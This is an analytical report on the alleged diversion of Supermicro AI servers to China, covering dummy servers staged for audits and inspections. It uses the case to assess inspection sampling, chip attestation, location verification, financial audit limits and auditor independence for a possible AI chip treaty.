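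Treaty inspectors can learn from the order of those steps. The investigators started from the chip designer's records and then went to look at the customer, so they did not have to rely on the records of Megaspeed or whichever vendor built its servers. In the New York case, Nvidia's records would probably have led investigators only as far as Supermicro.

Taiwan's case is the closest parallel to the New York one, because prosecutors there also accuse insiders. On 24 August 2026 they charged nine people, including two from Supermicro and one from Nvidia, with illegally exporting AI servers to China, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the servers contained Nvidia's B300, a newer accelerator than those in the New York indictment, and that investigators raided some of Supermicro's offices. Supermicro denies that its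 offices were raided and says it cooperated and gave police access to the computers of the employees under investigation.

The charge against an Nvidia employee matters when checking a vendor's shipments against Nvidia's deliveries, because that check is most reliable when nobody at either company has a reason to help the other hide something. Taiwanese prosecutors have yet to prove their case, and a person can take part in an illegal export without altering delivery figures. Still, inspectors who relied on Nvidia's totals would need some way to test them, such as the production records of the factories that make its chips.

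## On-site checks and the alleged dummy servers

Records can show a server's address, but someone has to go there to confirm that it arrived and stayed. According to US prosecutors, Supermicro audited Company-1's purchases on site in August 2025, and the Commerce Department inspected them in December. The defendants allegedly prepared for both checks with dummy servers, non-working copies of Supermicro's machines. Liaw denies the charges.

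### Supermicro's audit in August

A vendor audits a customer on site to confirm that the servers it sold are still where the customer said they would be. The U.S. Department of Justice says that the defendants staged thousands of dummy servers at the places where Company-1 claimed to be storing its purchases, after the real servers had gone to China. The department published photographs, taken in connection with the August audit, of some of the dummy servers in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented.

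One of Supermicro's auditors allegedly never saw the staged servers in person. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI* quotes the indictment's claim that the auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1 and received photos and videos of the servers from Sun. Scannell does not date the episode, so it may have happened during the August audit or another one. It is consistent with the earlier allegation that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor.

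Photographs from someone with something to hide are no more reliable than his word, because he chooses the warehouse, the angle and the boxes. Such photographs could still have given Supermicro a convincing file, with pictures of the right boxes at the right address and a report bearing the name of its own auditor.

Prosecutors have not explained how they learned about the August staging. They describe the defendants' encrypted messages, so the pictures may have come from the same phones. The audit does not seem to have exposed anything. Rybicki, an outside commentator quoted by Fortune (2026), called the site a "Potemkin warehouse", meaning one with a false front, and said the company's compliance function had apparently not detected the scheme.

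### The Commerce Department's inspection in December

The second check was a post-shipment verification, in which export-control officials visit a site to see whether exported goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* dates it to December 2025. According to the Justice Department, some of the dummy servers from the August audit reappeared at this check.

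Before the officials arrived, Sun and a broker allegedly unboxed the dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the machines and packaging, and put the dummies back into Supermicro boxes. The Indian Express reports that, according to the indictment, Sun also made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

Tom's Hardware reports that the labels came off the real servers. The Justice Department mentions only the dummies and the boxes, and by its account the real servers had left long before, so the department's version is more likely. The department does not explain why the labels needed changing. The officials may have planned to check specific serial numbers that the dummies did not yet carry.

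Surveillance cameras recorded the relabelling, and the Justice Department released stills showing the two men. It has not said who owned the cameras, when investigators obtained the footage, or whether the officers recognised the dummies on the day. Its releases describe only "an attempt to pass" the inspection. Liang's letter after the indictment claimed that the schemes had deceived federal authorities, but a company whose own audit had failed would have an interest in saying so. If the officers were deceived, the deception lasted at most about three months, until prosecutors filed the indictment.

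### What a label on a box can establish

An inspector who finds what looks like a server with the right serial number can confirm only that the label was at that address on that day. The object may not be the server that Supermicro sold, may not work, and may be gone the following week.

False labels can also disguise real chips. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that US prosecutors charged a New York man, Fanyue Gong, with hiring workers to replace the Nvidia labels on real accelerators with labels for a nonexistent company, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched the work at a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and agents seized equipment worth more than $30 million the next day.

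Replicas would inflate a count of accelerators, which would help a pass-through company that has to account for machines it no longer has. A state trying to stay under a cap would instead benefit from putting false labels on real accelerators, because the count would then be too low.

Storing the servers in a warehouse was itself a reason to suspect Company-1, which had told Supermicro that it would run them. Servers in use would have shown up on an electricity bill. A cloud company also loses money every month that a machine costing $250,000 or more sits unused. An auditor could have asked about the storage without checking any labels. But data centres often open late, so storage can have an innocent explanation, which the allegedly false leases would have supported.

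### How many servers to check

Inspectors can rarely test thousands of servers in one visit, so they test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose that a share *f* of the servers in a warehouse are replicas, and that inspectors recognise a replica with probability *d* when they check one. A server picked at random then exposes the fraud with probability *f* × *d*. If they check *n* servers:

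*chance of finding at least one replica = 1 − (1 − f × d)^n*

If 5% of the servers are replicas and inspectors check 60 at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one replica, provided they recognise every replica they check (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). The chance falls to 26% if they recognise only one in ten, and to zero if they recognise none.

| Chance of recognising a replica when checking one | 60 servers checked | 600 servers checked |
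|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 50% | 78% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

On these figures, 600 poor checks are as good as 60 perfect ones, but only if the misses are independent. Replicas from one workshop look alike, so inspectors who accept the first will probably accept the next. If only one inspection team in ten knows what to look for, the chance of exposure is at most 10%, however many boxes each team opens. The quality of each check therefore matters more than the number of checks.

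The sample must also be random. If 95% of the servers are real and the owner chooses which 60 to show, the inspectors will see 60 real ones.

Inspectors need a larger sample to detect a smaller fraud. If only 1% of the servers are replicas, inspectors who check 60 servers without error have a 45% chance of finding at least one, and they would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance. In a warehouse of 5,000 servers, that 1% would be 50 machines, or 400 missing accelerators at eight per server.

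Prosecutors describe a cruder fraud than either of these. If every machine in Company-1's warehouse was a replica, one good test of any of them would have exposed it.

### Switching the servers on

The simplest good test is to power on a server and run a standard calculation. A non-working replica would fail immediately, and a server with older accelerators would start but run the calculation too slowly. Inspectors could also read the accelerators' serial numbers electronically and compare them with the vendor's build record, a check that is harder to fool than reading a sticker.

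Testing a sample of 60 servers would take ten hours if inspectors tested six at once and each server took an hour to unpack, connect and test. Six eight-accelerator servers at full load draw about 60 kilowatts, so inspectors would need to bring a generator to some warehouses. If the servers are already running in a data centre, the owner may object that a test interrupts customers' work or exposes their data. Inspectors could then agree to test machines as customers finish with them, but this would give the owner some say over which ones are tested first.

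A buyer could also pass an inspection with real servers and ship them to China afterwards. Nuclear inspectors deal with this problem by leaving seals and cameras behind. In the New York case, cameras recorded preparations that officials on a scheduled visit would have missed. Cameras help only if inspectors control them or can trust the person who does, and if someone watches the footage.

### Visits without notice

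Staging thousands of dummy servers takes time, and the alleged relabelling in December took place before the officials came. If they had arrived unannounced, they might have found replicas with the wrong serial numbers. An unannounced visit is less useful against a buyer who keeps a finished set of replicas in place all year, and some of Company-1's dummies apparently remained available from August to December. Unannounced visits therefore work best when inspectors also use a test that a replica cannot pass.

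Surprise inspections are also harder to carry out abroad. A vendor's sales contract can give it the right to enter the buyer's site, but if the buyer delays its auditors, the vendor's main remedy is to stop selling. US officials generally need the host government's agreement to inspect a site, and word of the visit could leak while they arrange it. The US has few export-control officers overseas, and each covers several countries, so most buyers could expect a long wait before any visit.

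### Who chooses the inspector

The alleged entertainment in Southeast Asia is one example of a buyer influencing an inspector, and Covering Katy News describes another. Prosecutors charged Benlin Yuan, an executive of a Virginia company with a Beijing owner, with helping to recruit inspectors for mislabelled accelerators and telling them not to reveal that the goods were bound for China.

Taiwanese prosecutors allege that insiders reported a site check that had not been properly done, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Supermicro and Nvidia required staff from both companies to visit the site for any order of more than eight servers with Nvidia's B300 accelerators. A Taiwanese reseller ordered 130, supposedly for a data centre that lacked the electricity and bandwidth to run them. The defendants allegedly knew this, but had a manager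 at Nvidia's Taiwan office tell the company that the verification was complete. Supermicro then agreed to the sale. Prosecutors say the reseller resold 74 of the servers, and the authorities seized the other 56 in Taiwan.

The rule was sensible and would have covered a much smaller order than Company-1's, but it let people who stood to gain from the sale report on the visit. Someone outside the sale could have asked the electricity supplier whether the building had enough spare power for the servers. A B300 server draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them need about 1.8 megawatts before cooling.

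A vendor could pay an outside firm to make such visits, choose the firm by lot, and have it report to the board instead of the sales department. This would cost little compared with an order worth tens of millions of dollars. The firm would still have a conflict of interest, because it would want the vendor's business next year. Government inspectors have no such commercial motive, but even an independent inspector can be deceived by a good replica. The defendants allegedly staged the dummies for government inspectors who came in December.

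### Proof of identity from the accelerator

Inspectors can get some of the evidence from the accelerators themselves. Nvidia builds a secret key into every H100 and every later data-centre accelerator. An inspector sends the accelerator a random number, the accelerator returns it with a digital signature made with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against a certificate from Nvidia. A plastic and metal copy cannot produce the signature, even if it carries a sticker from a real server.

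On its own, the signature proves only that a genuine accelerator answered from somewhere. A replica in a Thai warehouse could, in principle, contain a small computer that relayed the question over the internet to the real accelerator in China. Inspectors on site can prevent this by disconnecting the server from the network, but they still have to trust Nvidia's certificates, and therefore its staff.

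### Proof of location from a distance

Inspectors can check an accelerator's location remotely by timing how long it takes to answer a question. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted computer in Bangkok sends the accelerator a question and receives a signed answer 5 milliseconds later, the signal covered at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the accelerator is within 750 kilometres of Bangkok. The nearest point in China is a little over 800 kilometres from Bangkok, so the accelerator is not in China.

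Delay can only make an accelerator look further away than it is. An answer that takes 30 milliseconds could come from China or from a Thai data centre with a slow connection, so it does not show which country the accelerator is in. The time the accelerator needs to compute its signature adds to the delay, so the method works only if that time is very short or engineers can measure it accurately. Trusted computers would have to be close to the data centres, and near a border they might not be able to tell which side an accelerator is on.

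Location verification has moved from proposals towards products. The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require it for export-controlled accelerators. In December 2025, Nvidia described optional software that would let data-centre operators monitor their accelerators, including their location. A smuggler would not install optional software, so it would help inspectors only if sellers or governments made it a condition of sale.

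Remote proof also requires the accelerators to be running and connected, and Company-1's servers were supposedly in storage. A vendor could allow for this by giving each accelerator, say, 90 days from delivery to respond, and pausing further orders from any customer whose machines did not. This would also penalise honest buyers whose data centres were late. Some secure sites keep their servers off outside networks and would need visits instead.

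Accelerators that fail to answer would be a reason to visit, but would not in themselves prove diversion. If a customer has 40,000 accelerators and 2% are switched off or broken at any time, 800 would normally fail to answer. Inspectors could ask to see all 800, or a random sample, and test them on the spot. If the customer claimed that they had broken down, the vendor's repair records should show that some were returned.

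## What audited accounts can and cannot show about where chips are

Inspectors would need new agreements with companies and governments to visit buyers or check accelerators remotely, but every listed server vendor already pays an outside firm to audit its accounts once a year. That firm can ask for invoices, bank records and stock lists. An audit is good evidence that a vendor's sales happened and of what they were worth, but it shows very little about where the accelerators are.

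### What the opinion covers

Auditors of US-listed companies follow rules set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The auditor's opinion covers the company's balance sheet, income statement, cash flow statement and notes. The notes are the most useful part for an inspector because they break down sales by region, disclose any customer that brings in 10% or more of revenue, and list dealings with related parties.

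The audit opinion does not cover the number of servers sold, their serial numbers or the end users' names, although an auditor may see all of these on documents. It also does not cover press releases. When Supermicro (2026) announced its results for the year to June 2026, it said its auditor had not "audited, reviewed, compiled or performed any procedures" on the figures.

Auditors break each figure into claims they can test. AS 1105, the PCAOB's standard on evidence, lists five kinds of claim, and two matter most for counting chips. Existence (or occurrence, for a transaction) means that what the company recorded is real. Completeness means that the company left nothing out.

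### How an auditor would test a sale to Company-1

Suppose Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the New York indictment, ordered 100 servers at $400,000 each, took delivery in May and still owed the $40 million on 30 June.

The auditor would probably start with confirmation, which means writing to the customer to check what it owes. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, auditors choose which debts to check, send the requests themselves and receive the replies directly, so that the company cannot alter them. They can leave the amount blank for the customer to fill in, which gives better evidence but draws fewer replies. If no reply comes, they look at later payments, shipping papers, orders and contracts. The current version of the standard applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, so Supermicro's year to 30 June 2025 was among the first it covered.

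If the prosecutors are right, Company-1 could have answered the letter honestly, because it had ordered the servers, received them and owed the money. The shipping papers and the later payment would also have been genuine. Auditors have to consider whether a customer has a motive to mislead them, and they can ask about side agreements, such as a secret right to return the goods. But they need to know only whether the debt is real, which doesn't depend on who runs the servers.

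Auditors also attend stock counts, the part of an audit closest to an inspector's work. The PCAOB's *AS 2510* requires them to make or watch some physical counts, because testing the records is never enough to establish how much stock a company holds. Supermicro held $12.9 billion of stock, or 43% of its assets, at 30 June 2026, up from $4.7 billion a year earlier. An auditor who watches a count can help confirm the closing stock in an inspector's calculation if the stock list shows how many accelerators each machine contains.

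An auditor's inventory count covers only what the company says it still owns. Company-1's 100 servers left Supermicro's stock list in May, and the auditor has no right to enter Company-1's warehouse to look for them. When a vendor stores its own stock in another company's warehouse, the auditor normally gets written confirmation from the warehouse. But a server already recorded as sold is not on the stock list, even if it is still in that warehouse, and the auditor would find it only by picking that sale for testing. Before 2017, Supermicro booked some sales early, while the goods were still in such warehouses.

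The PCAOB's *Auditing Standards* also include AS 2410, a standard on related parties. The auditor has to check that the company has properly identified and disclosed its related parties, and to look into the business purpose of its dealings with them. This work could reveal a pass-through company owned by a manager's family, but it would not normally reveal one owned by people with no ties to the company.

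At the end of the audit, the chief executive and finance chief normally sign the letter of representations described earlier, which under AS 2805 also covers violations of the law that could affect the accounts. They can sign it truthfully if nobody has told them about a diversion. Supermicro's 2026 investigation found no evidence that its current senior managers had known of one.

An audit could miss false end-user statements and leases because they support no figure in the accounts, so the auditor may never ask for them. Under AS 1105, auditors are not expected to be experts at spotting forgeries, but they must investigate if something suggests that a document is not authentic.

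### The accounts of a diverted sale

Supermicro's gross margin in the year to June 2026 was 10.8%, so a server that it sold for $400,000 would have cost it about $357,000. When it delivers the server, it records $400,000 of revenue and $400,000 owed by the customer, and moves $357,000 from inventory to costs. When the customer pays, the amount owed becomes cash. These entries, and the gross profit of about $43,000, are the same whether the server runs in Bangkok or goes on to Shenzhen.

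An auditor is right to approve these entries, so BDO could give clean opinions on accounts that included sales to Company-1, even if every end-user statement from that customer was false.

On 11 August 2026, Supermicro warned investors that its board's export investigation could affect its new and earlier results. Nine days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *SMCI Clears Senior Management In Export Control Investigation*, it reported no evidence that possible diversion had made its published accounts unreliable. The investigators had looked at the sales described in the indictment and at sales to some other buyers of controlled products, according to 聯合新聞網's *美超微完成獨立調查、強化出口合規機制 3人涉違反美出口管制法遭訴*. Supermicro had an interest in this finding, but the finding could be correct even if prosecutors prove everything in the indictment.

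Diversion can still affect the accounts in other ways, most obviously through a fine. The civil penalty for breaking US export controls can reach twice the value of the transaction. For the $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China in the spring of 2025, the maximum would be about $1 billion, or more than a third of Supermicro's pre-tax income for the year to June 2026. A company has to record such a loss once it is probable and the company can estimate it, and may have to disclose it sooner. The authorities have not charged Supermicro or announced a fine.

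Diversion could also make a customer a related party. Under US accounting rules, related parties include anyone who can influence a company so strongly that it might not pursue its own interests. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang directed Company-1's executives to place orders. If their influence was that strong, Supermicro might have had to disclose the sales as related-party dealings. Leaving that out would have made its accounts incomplete, even if every amount was correct. Prosecutors have not made that claim, and Liaw denies the charges.

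### The auditor's limited duty to look for crimes

US law gives auditors a narrow duty to look for illegal acts. According to the SEC's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, auditors must plan every audit so that they can be reasonably sure of finding any crime that directly changes the figures in the accounts by a significant amount. The legal term is "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence.

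Tax fraud directly affects a company's accounts, because tax law determines how much tax the company must record. An export violation usually affects them indirectly, through a possible fine. Auditors must follow up specific signs of violations with indirect effects but do not have to search for such violations, and under AS 2405 an ordinary audit gives no assurance of finding them.

The definition of an illegal act narrows the duty further. The Center for Audit Quality, an American industry group for auditors, quotes the PCAOB's definition (CAQ 2021), which covers violations by the audited company or by managers and employees acting on its behalf. If a customer lies to a vendor and sends the vendor's servers to China without the involvement of anyone at the vendor, the vendor's auditor has no illegal act by its client to find. The conduct alleged against Liaw and Chang would fall within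 the definition, because prosecutors say the two men were trying to increase Supermicro's sales.

An auditor's duty becomes broader once they notice a possible violation. Global Relay's *PCAOB spotlight on auditor responsibilities in making comms about illegal acts* reports that auditors must evaluate it, whichever law it concerns and however small it seems, and may have to take it to the audit committee. If it is material and the company fails to deal with it, the auditor reports to the full board, which must then tell the SEC within one business day. EY's questions about 11 export transactions in 2024 show that auditors sometimes come across export problems.

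In June 2023 the PCAOB (2023) proposed a broader duty for auditors to identify the laws whose violation could materially affect a company's accounts, then assess and respond to the risk. For a company that sells billions of dollars' worth of accelerators abroad, those laws would probably have included export controls. The board had not adopted the proposal by June 2026. Even under the proposed rule, auditors would have been checking whether the vendor obeyed the law, and a vendor deceived by its customer may have obeyed it.

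### Three ways to assign a sale to a country

The regional sales figures in the notes to a vendor's accounts may not show where its machines are, because US accounting rules let each company choose how to assign sales to countries, as long as it explains the method.

Suppose a Beijing-based cloud company buys 100 servers through a subsidiary in Singapore, and the vendor delivers them to Malaysia. The vendor could record the sale under Singapore by billing address, Malaysia by delivery address, or China by headquarters. An auditor could approve any of the three, because the audit opinion concerns whether the vendor followed its stated method.

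In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion of sales to Singapore, or 18% of its revenue, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2%. Nvidia said in its annual report that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoicing. Counting accelerators by billing address would have overstated the amount of equipment in Singapore at least ninefold.

Supermicro assigns its international sales to the country or region to which it ships the products. That is better for counting chips, but it stops at the first delivery. Stock Analysis' *Super Micro Computer, Inc. (SMCI)*, a page on a financial data site, gives these figures from its annual reports:

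| Region | Sales, year to June 2024 | Sales, year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $10.2 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Asia | $2.9 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Europe | $1.3 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Other countries | $0.6 billion | $0.7 billion |

Deliveries to Company-1 would correctly count as sales to Asia. The servers that allegedly went on to China would still be in Asia, so a table based on final destination would show the same total for the region. Inspectors would need figures for each country.

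Changes over time are slightly more informative. Supermicro told investors in August 2026 that its Asian sales for the latest quarter were 11% of the total and half what they had been a year earlier. That implies Asian sales of about $2.4 billion in the three months to June 2025, or roughly two-fifths of all sales in that period, compared with a quarter over the full year. The alleged burst of shipments to China took place in the same three months. If Company-1 bought all $510 million of those servers in that period, they would be about a fifth of the Asian total. But honest customers also had reason to hurry before the licensing rule due on 15 May, and one large data centre could account for the rise.

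The note on large customers has a similar gap. One operator of large data centres accounted for 28% of Supermicro's revenue in the year to June 2026, or about $10.9 billion. If it spent all of that on eight-accelerator servers at $250,000 to $500,000 each, it bought between 175,000 and 350,000 accelerators. Supermicro has to disclose the percentage, but not the customer's name or where the machines are.

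### How many accelerators fit inside a rounding error

Auditors set a materiality threshold, the size at which an error would matter to a reasonable investor, and plan their tests around it rather than looking for every error. The auditing standard, AS 2105, sets no percentage, but 5% of pre-tax income is a common starting point. BDO has not published its threshold for Supermicro, and American auditors, unlike British ones, do not have to.

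Supermicro's preliminary pre-tax income for the year to June 2026 was $2,789 million, and 5% of that is $139 million. The number of accelerators this amount represents depends on how they come to be missing from the accounts.

Suppose a vendor ships servers without recording the sale and writes them off as scrap. The accounts include the cost but not the revenue, so they understate profit by the full price of the servers. Unrecorded sales would have to total $139 million to reach the threshold.

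Now suppose the vendor records neither the sale nor the cost, and keeps the servers on its stock list after they have gone. Profit is then understated only by the margin on the sale. At a 10.8% margin, the vendor could leave out $1.29 billion of sales before profit was understated by $139 million.

| Assumed price per server | Accelerators missing if the cost is recorded | Accelerators missing if neither sale nor cost is recorded |
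|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | about 4,500 | about 41,000 |
| $400,000 | about 2,800 | about 26,000 |
| $500,000 | about 2,200 | about 21,000 |

The right-hand column is an upper limit that a real vendor would be unlikely to reach. The stock list would include about $1.15 billion of missing servers, or 9% of all stock, which an auditor at the stock count should notice. Auditors also set lower limits for their tests of individual accounts, often half to three-quarters of the overall threshold, and usually ask managers to correct the smaller errors they find. The middle column is more realistic because an auditor could much more easily miss a few hundred servers among a year's scrap and returns.

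The SEC's staff warned in 1999 that auditors should not apply the 5% rule mechanically. A smaller error can be material if, for example, it conceals an unlawful transaction. So an auditor who discovered that a vendor had written off 50 servers to hide a sale to a banned buyer could not dismiss the matter as too small. But the auditor might not discover the write-off, because audit tests are designed to find larger errors.

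The threshold also moves with profit, which has little to do with the number of chips. In the year to June 2025, pre-tax income was $1,212 million, so the 5% threshold was $61 million, equivalent to about 1,000 to 1,900 accelerators in the cases where the cost is recorded. The threshold more than doubled the following year. Supermicro earned over half of that year's pre-tax income in the quarter to June 2026, which raised the threshold even though AI sales fell from more than $8 billion in the previous quarter to about $6.7 billion. A treaty would need a tolerance measured in accelerators, such as 1% of a vendor's shipments.

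None of these limits applies to a diverted sale that is recorded accurately. Even if Company-1 had bought ten times as much, its purchases would have caused no error in Supermicro's reported profit.

### From the ledger to the warehouse door, or the other way

Auditors test whether a recorded sale is real by tracing its ledger entry back to the supporting documents. They put much of their effort into this because managers usually want sales to look higher than they are. Under PCAOB rules, auditors should presume a risk of fraud in how a company recognises revenue.

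To find accelerators missing from a vendor's ledger, an inspector has to start with evidence of shipments and check it against the ledger. Suppose a vendor made 10,000 deliveries in a year and recorded 9,900 of them. An auditor who picks 300 entries from the ledger will find papers for all 300, because the ledger doesn't include the missing deliveries. An inspector who picks 300 deliveries at random from a full list of shipments and looks for each in the ledger has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that the vendor left out.

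The test depends on a complete list of shipments, and staff who hid a delivery may also have removed it from the vendor's shipping log. Carriers' waybills and export filings are better starting points because outsiders keep copies. So are Nvidia's records of the serial numbers it delivered to the vendor. An inspector could choose 300 of those numbers and ask the vendor to show that each accelerator was in stock, returned, scrapped or on an invoice.

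Auditors look for omissions where companies are tempted to make them, usually in debts. AS 2310 uses money owed to a company as its example of checking that recorded amounts exist, and money the company owes as its example of checking that the records are complete. An auditor who asks Nvidia how much Supermicro owes it might uncover a purchase of accelerators that Supermicro never recorded. This would be valuable to an inspector, but the check would miss any purchase that Supermicro had paid for by the end of the year. Supermicro owed its suppliers $2.2 billion at 30 June 2026, after a year in which its cost of sales was $34.8 billion.

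A vendor's ledger can help an inspector find accelerators that a state is hiding. Vendors normally benefit from reporting more sales, so the ledger is likely to include sales that the state left out of its declaration. This is less true of a vendor that sells secretly to a banned buyer, or one whose own government wants the chips hidden. Managers who have already met their quarterly target may also hold some sales back for the next quarter.

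Testing Supermicro's books for omitted sales would not have exposed Company-1, because its purchases would have appeared in both the shipping papers and the ledger. If prosecutors are right, the gap was in Company-1's records. A company that runs its own servers lists them as equipment and writes down their value each year, and its auditor can ask to see them. A company that resells them records sales income instead. If Company-1 is Thai, as Tom's Hardware reports, it had to file audited accounts, and an inspector could have looked there for $2.5 billion of servers.

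## The audit assurance a chip treaty would need

An inspector who finds that $2.5 billion of servers are missing from one buyer's books has learned about one buyer. A treaty would need someone to vouch for a whole country, in a sentence such as this:

*On 31 December, State B held 100,000 accelerators of the H100 class, at the 14 sites listed in the annex.*

Auditors can give an opinion on a company's accounts more easily because managers prepare the accounts under published rules. Nobody has agreed on such rules for counting accelerators, so the treaty would have to include them. The hardest word to define would be "held". State B might contain accelerators that a foreign cloud company owns, that have broken down, or that are passing through a customs warehouse on the way to a neighbour. A simple rule would count every accelerator on a state's territory, whoever owns it and whether or not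 it works, until an inspector sees it destroyed. Accelerators in transit could stay in the exporting state's count until the importing state's customs office clears them. State B would then not have to account for the 800 accelerators in the earlier example, which the vendor had recorded as sold but not yet shipped.

The treaty would also have to define "class". A B200 has about 2.3 times the performance of an H100 on the measure used in US export rules, so a state that replaced every H100 with a B200 would more than double its computing power without changing its total number of chips. The declaration should therefore list accelerators by model.

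The sentence claims both that the 100,000 accelerators exist and that State B has no others. An accounting firm can count the accelerators at the listed sites, but it has no list of the buildings a government might be hiding, so no firm could honestly sign the whole sentence. A treaty could instead have auditors certify what each vendor received, shipped and kept, and look for the same accelerators at the companies that bought them. Treaty inspectors would then compare the results with the state's declaration and decide whether anything was missing.

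### What an auditor could sign

Auditors already certify things other than money, such as how much greenhouse gas a company emits. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose auditing rules most countries outside the United States use, sets the general rules for this work in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The standard allows reasonable assurance, in which the auditor gathers enough evidence to state an opinion, and limited assurance, which takes less work.

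An auditor can also carry out a list of checks that the client has agreed to and report the results. IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)*, in force since 2022, sets the rules for this work. IAASB's *Draft ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2018) stated that such work does not lead to an "opinion or conclusion in any form".

| Engagement | What the auditor reports | Where a treaty could use it |
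|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | The vendor's count is correct in all material respects | Yearly count of accelerators received, shipped and in stock |
| Limited assurance | Nothing came to light to suggest that the count is wrong | Quarterly updates between yearly counts |
| Agreed procedures | What the auditor did and found | Visits to the first buyer |

Limited assurance would be too weak for the yearly count, because an auditor who samples 11 transactions that miss a problem can truthfully report that nothing came to light. Supermicro's special committee was not carrying out an assurance engagement in 2024, but it similarly reported that it saw no sign that anyone knew of diversion. If prosecutors are right, a director was helping to run a diversion scheme at the time.

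Agreed procedures suit site visits because the report has to describe what the auditor did. One of Supermicro's auditors allegedly never saw Company-1's staged servers and relied on photos and videos from Sun. Readers of a report that listed "viewed photographs supplied by a contractor" would have seen how little the check was worth. The weakness is that the parties choose the procedures, so the treaty body should write the list and include the power-on test described earlier.

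Accountants would need engineers for that test. IAASB (2026) amended its standards for work that begins on or after 15 December 2026, to match new ethics rules that require auditors to consider whether the outside experts they use are competent and objective. Objectivity could be a problem, since many of the people who know these servers well work for the chip designers, the vendors or their customers.

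### An error limit in chips

The threshold for a material error in Supermicro's accounts more than doubled in a year because its profit rose. A treaty should instead base its threshold on the number of accelerators that could do harm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) aims to detect the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s (a version of the H100 for the Chinese market) in about two months. A threshold of 2,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other models, would therefore be reasonable for a whole country.

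A percentage error tolerance would be simpler but too loose. Supermicro's AI sales in the first half of 2026 were roughly $14.7 billion. At $250,000 to $500,000 a server, that is 235,000 to 470,000 accelerators, so a 1% error would be 2,400 to 4,700 accelerators. One vendor could therefore exceed the whole country's limit in six months and still pass the audit.

If ten vendors sell to State B, each vendor's auditor would have to work to a limit of about 200 accelerators, or less than 0.1% of those shipments. Financial auditors would find that impossibly strict because they test samples of invoices. The limit is more achievable for accelerators because software can compare every serial number on Nvidia's delivery list with the vendor's build records, shipments and stock, and list the ones that do not match. But if the vendor has kept poor build records, the comparison will produce many innocent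 mismatches, and the auditor should then refuse to give an opinion.

The accuracy of that comparison also depends on who can change the records. BDO found weak controls over some of Supermicro's IT systems, and an employee who can alter a shipment record can also alter a serial number. The treaty could require vendors to send each day's list of serial numbers to the treaty body, which could then detect later changes by comparing the vendor's records with its own copy.

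### Who appoints and pays the auditor

Supermicro paid its auditors, EY and BDO, and funded both of its board's investigations. Chang allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor for Company-1. A treaty would need auditors and investigators whose future work does not depend on the companies they examine.

In 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues published an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For one group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely than auditors under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit.

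Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, studied a clothing brand's checks on working conditions at its suppliers and found that the brand's own staff recorded more violations than outside auditors. This is some evidence for letting vendors audit their customers, but a server vendor has more to lose by finding violations, because its customers pay it, whereas the brand was buying from the factories it checked.

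*Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, by Grunewald and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, contains the most detailed audit proposal for chips. Importers would have to hire a private audit firm accredited by BIS, which would approve the firm's audit plan and could penalise the firm for not following it. Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' price.

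That works out at about $3,000 per inspection, which looks low for a visit that may involve a flight, an engineer and a generator. But even $30,000 per inspection would come to only $25 a year for each accelerator, or $200 for a server that costs $250,000 or more, so cost is a weak objection to regular visits. The larger problem is that the importer picks the firm, and if the New York prosecutors are right, Company-1 would have looked for a lenient one. Collecting a small fee on each accelerator and letting the treaty body assign firms by lot would remove that choice at almost no extra cost.

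Official inspectors would avoid the conflict of interest, but there are too few of them. According to Grunewald, BIS makes about 1,500 checks a year on all the goods it controls and has one officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. One million accelerators would need 840 inspections a year. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) describes a Commerce Department audit that found regulators were not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up.

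### The first buyer's books and sites

Supermicro's financial auditor had no right to enter Company-1's warehouse or read its ledger. A treaty could require every vendor to make these audit rights a condition of sale. The buyer would keep a register of its accelerators by serial number and site, and show the auditor its equipment list, sales invoices and electricity bills.

BIS already imposes a similar requirement on a small group of foreign data centres that it has approved in advance. They must keep inventory logs, which its ordinary record-keeping rules do not cover, and report twice a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald (2026) in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that tracking chips once a foreign company has them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. A treaty could supply that cooperation where the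 buyer's country has joined, but elsewhere the vendor could only refuse to sell.

Site visits need rules for verifying people as well as machines. Avellar and Grunewald report the indictment's allegation that a defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection of the dummy servers. They recommend that companies submit their representatives' names and credentials beforehand, and that inspectors check them on arrival.

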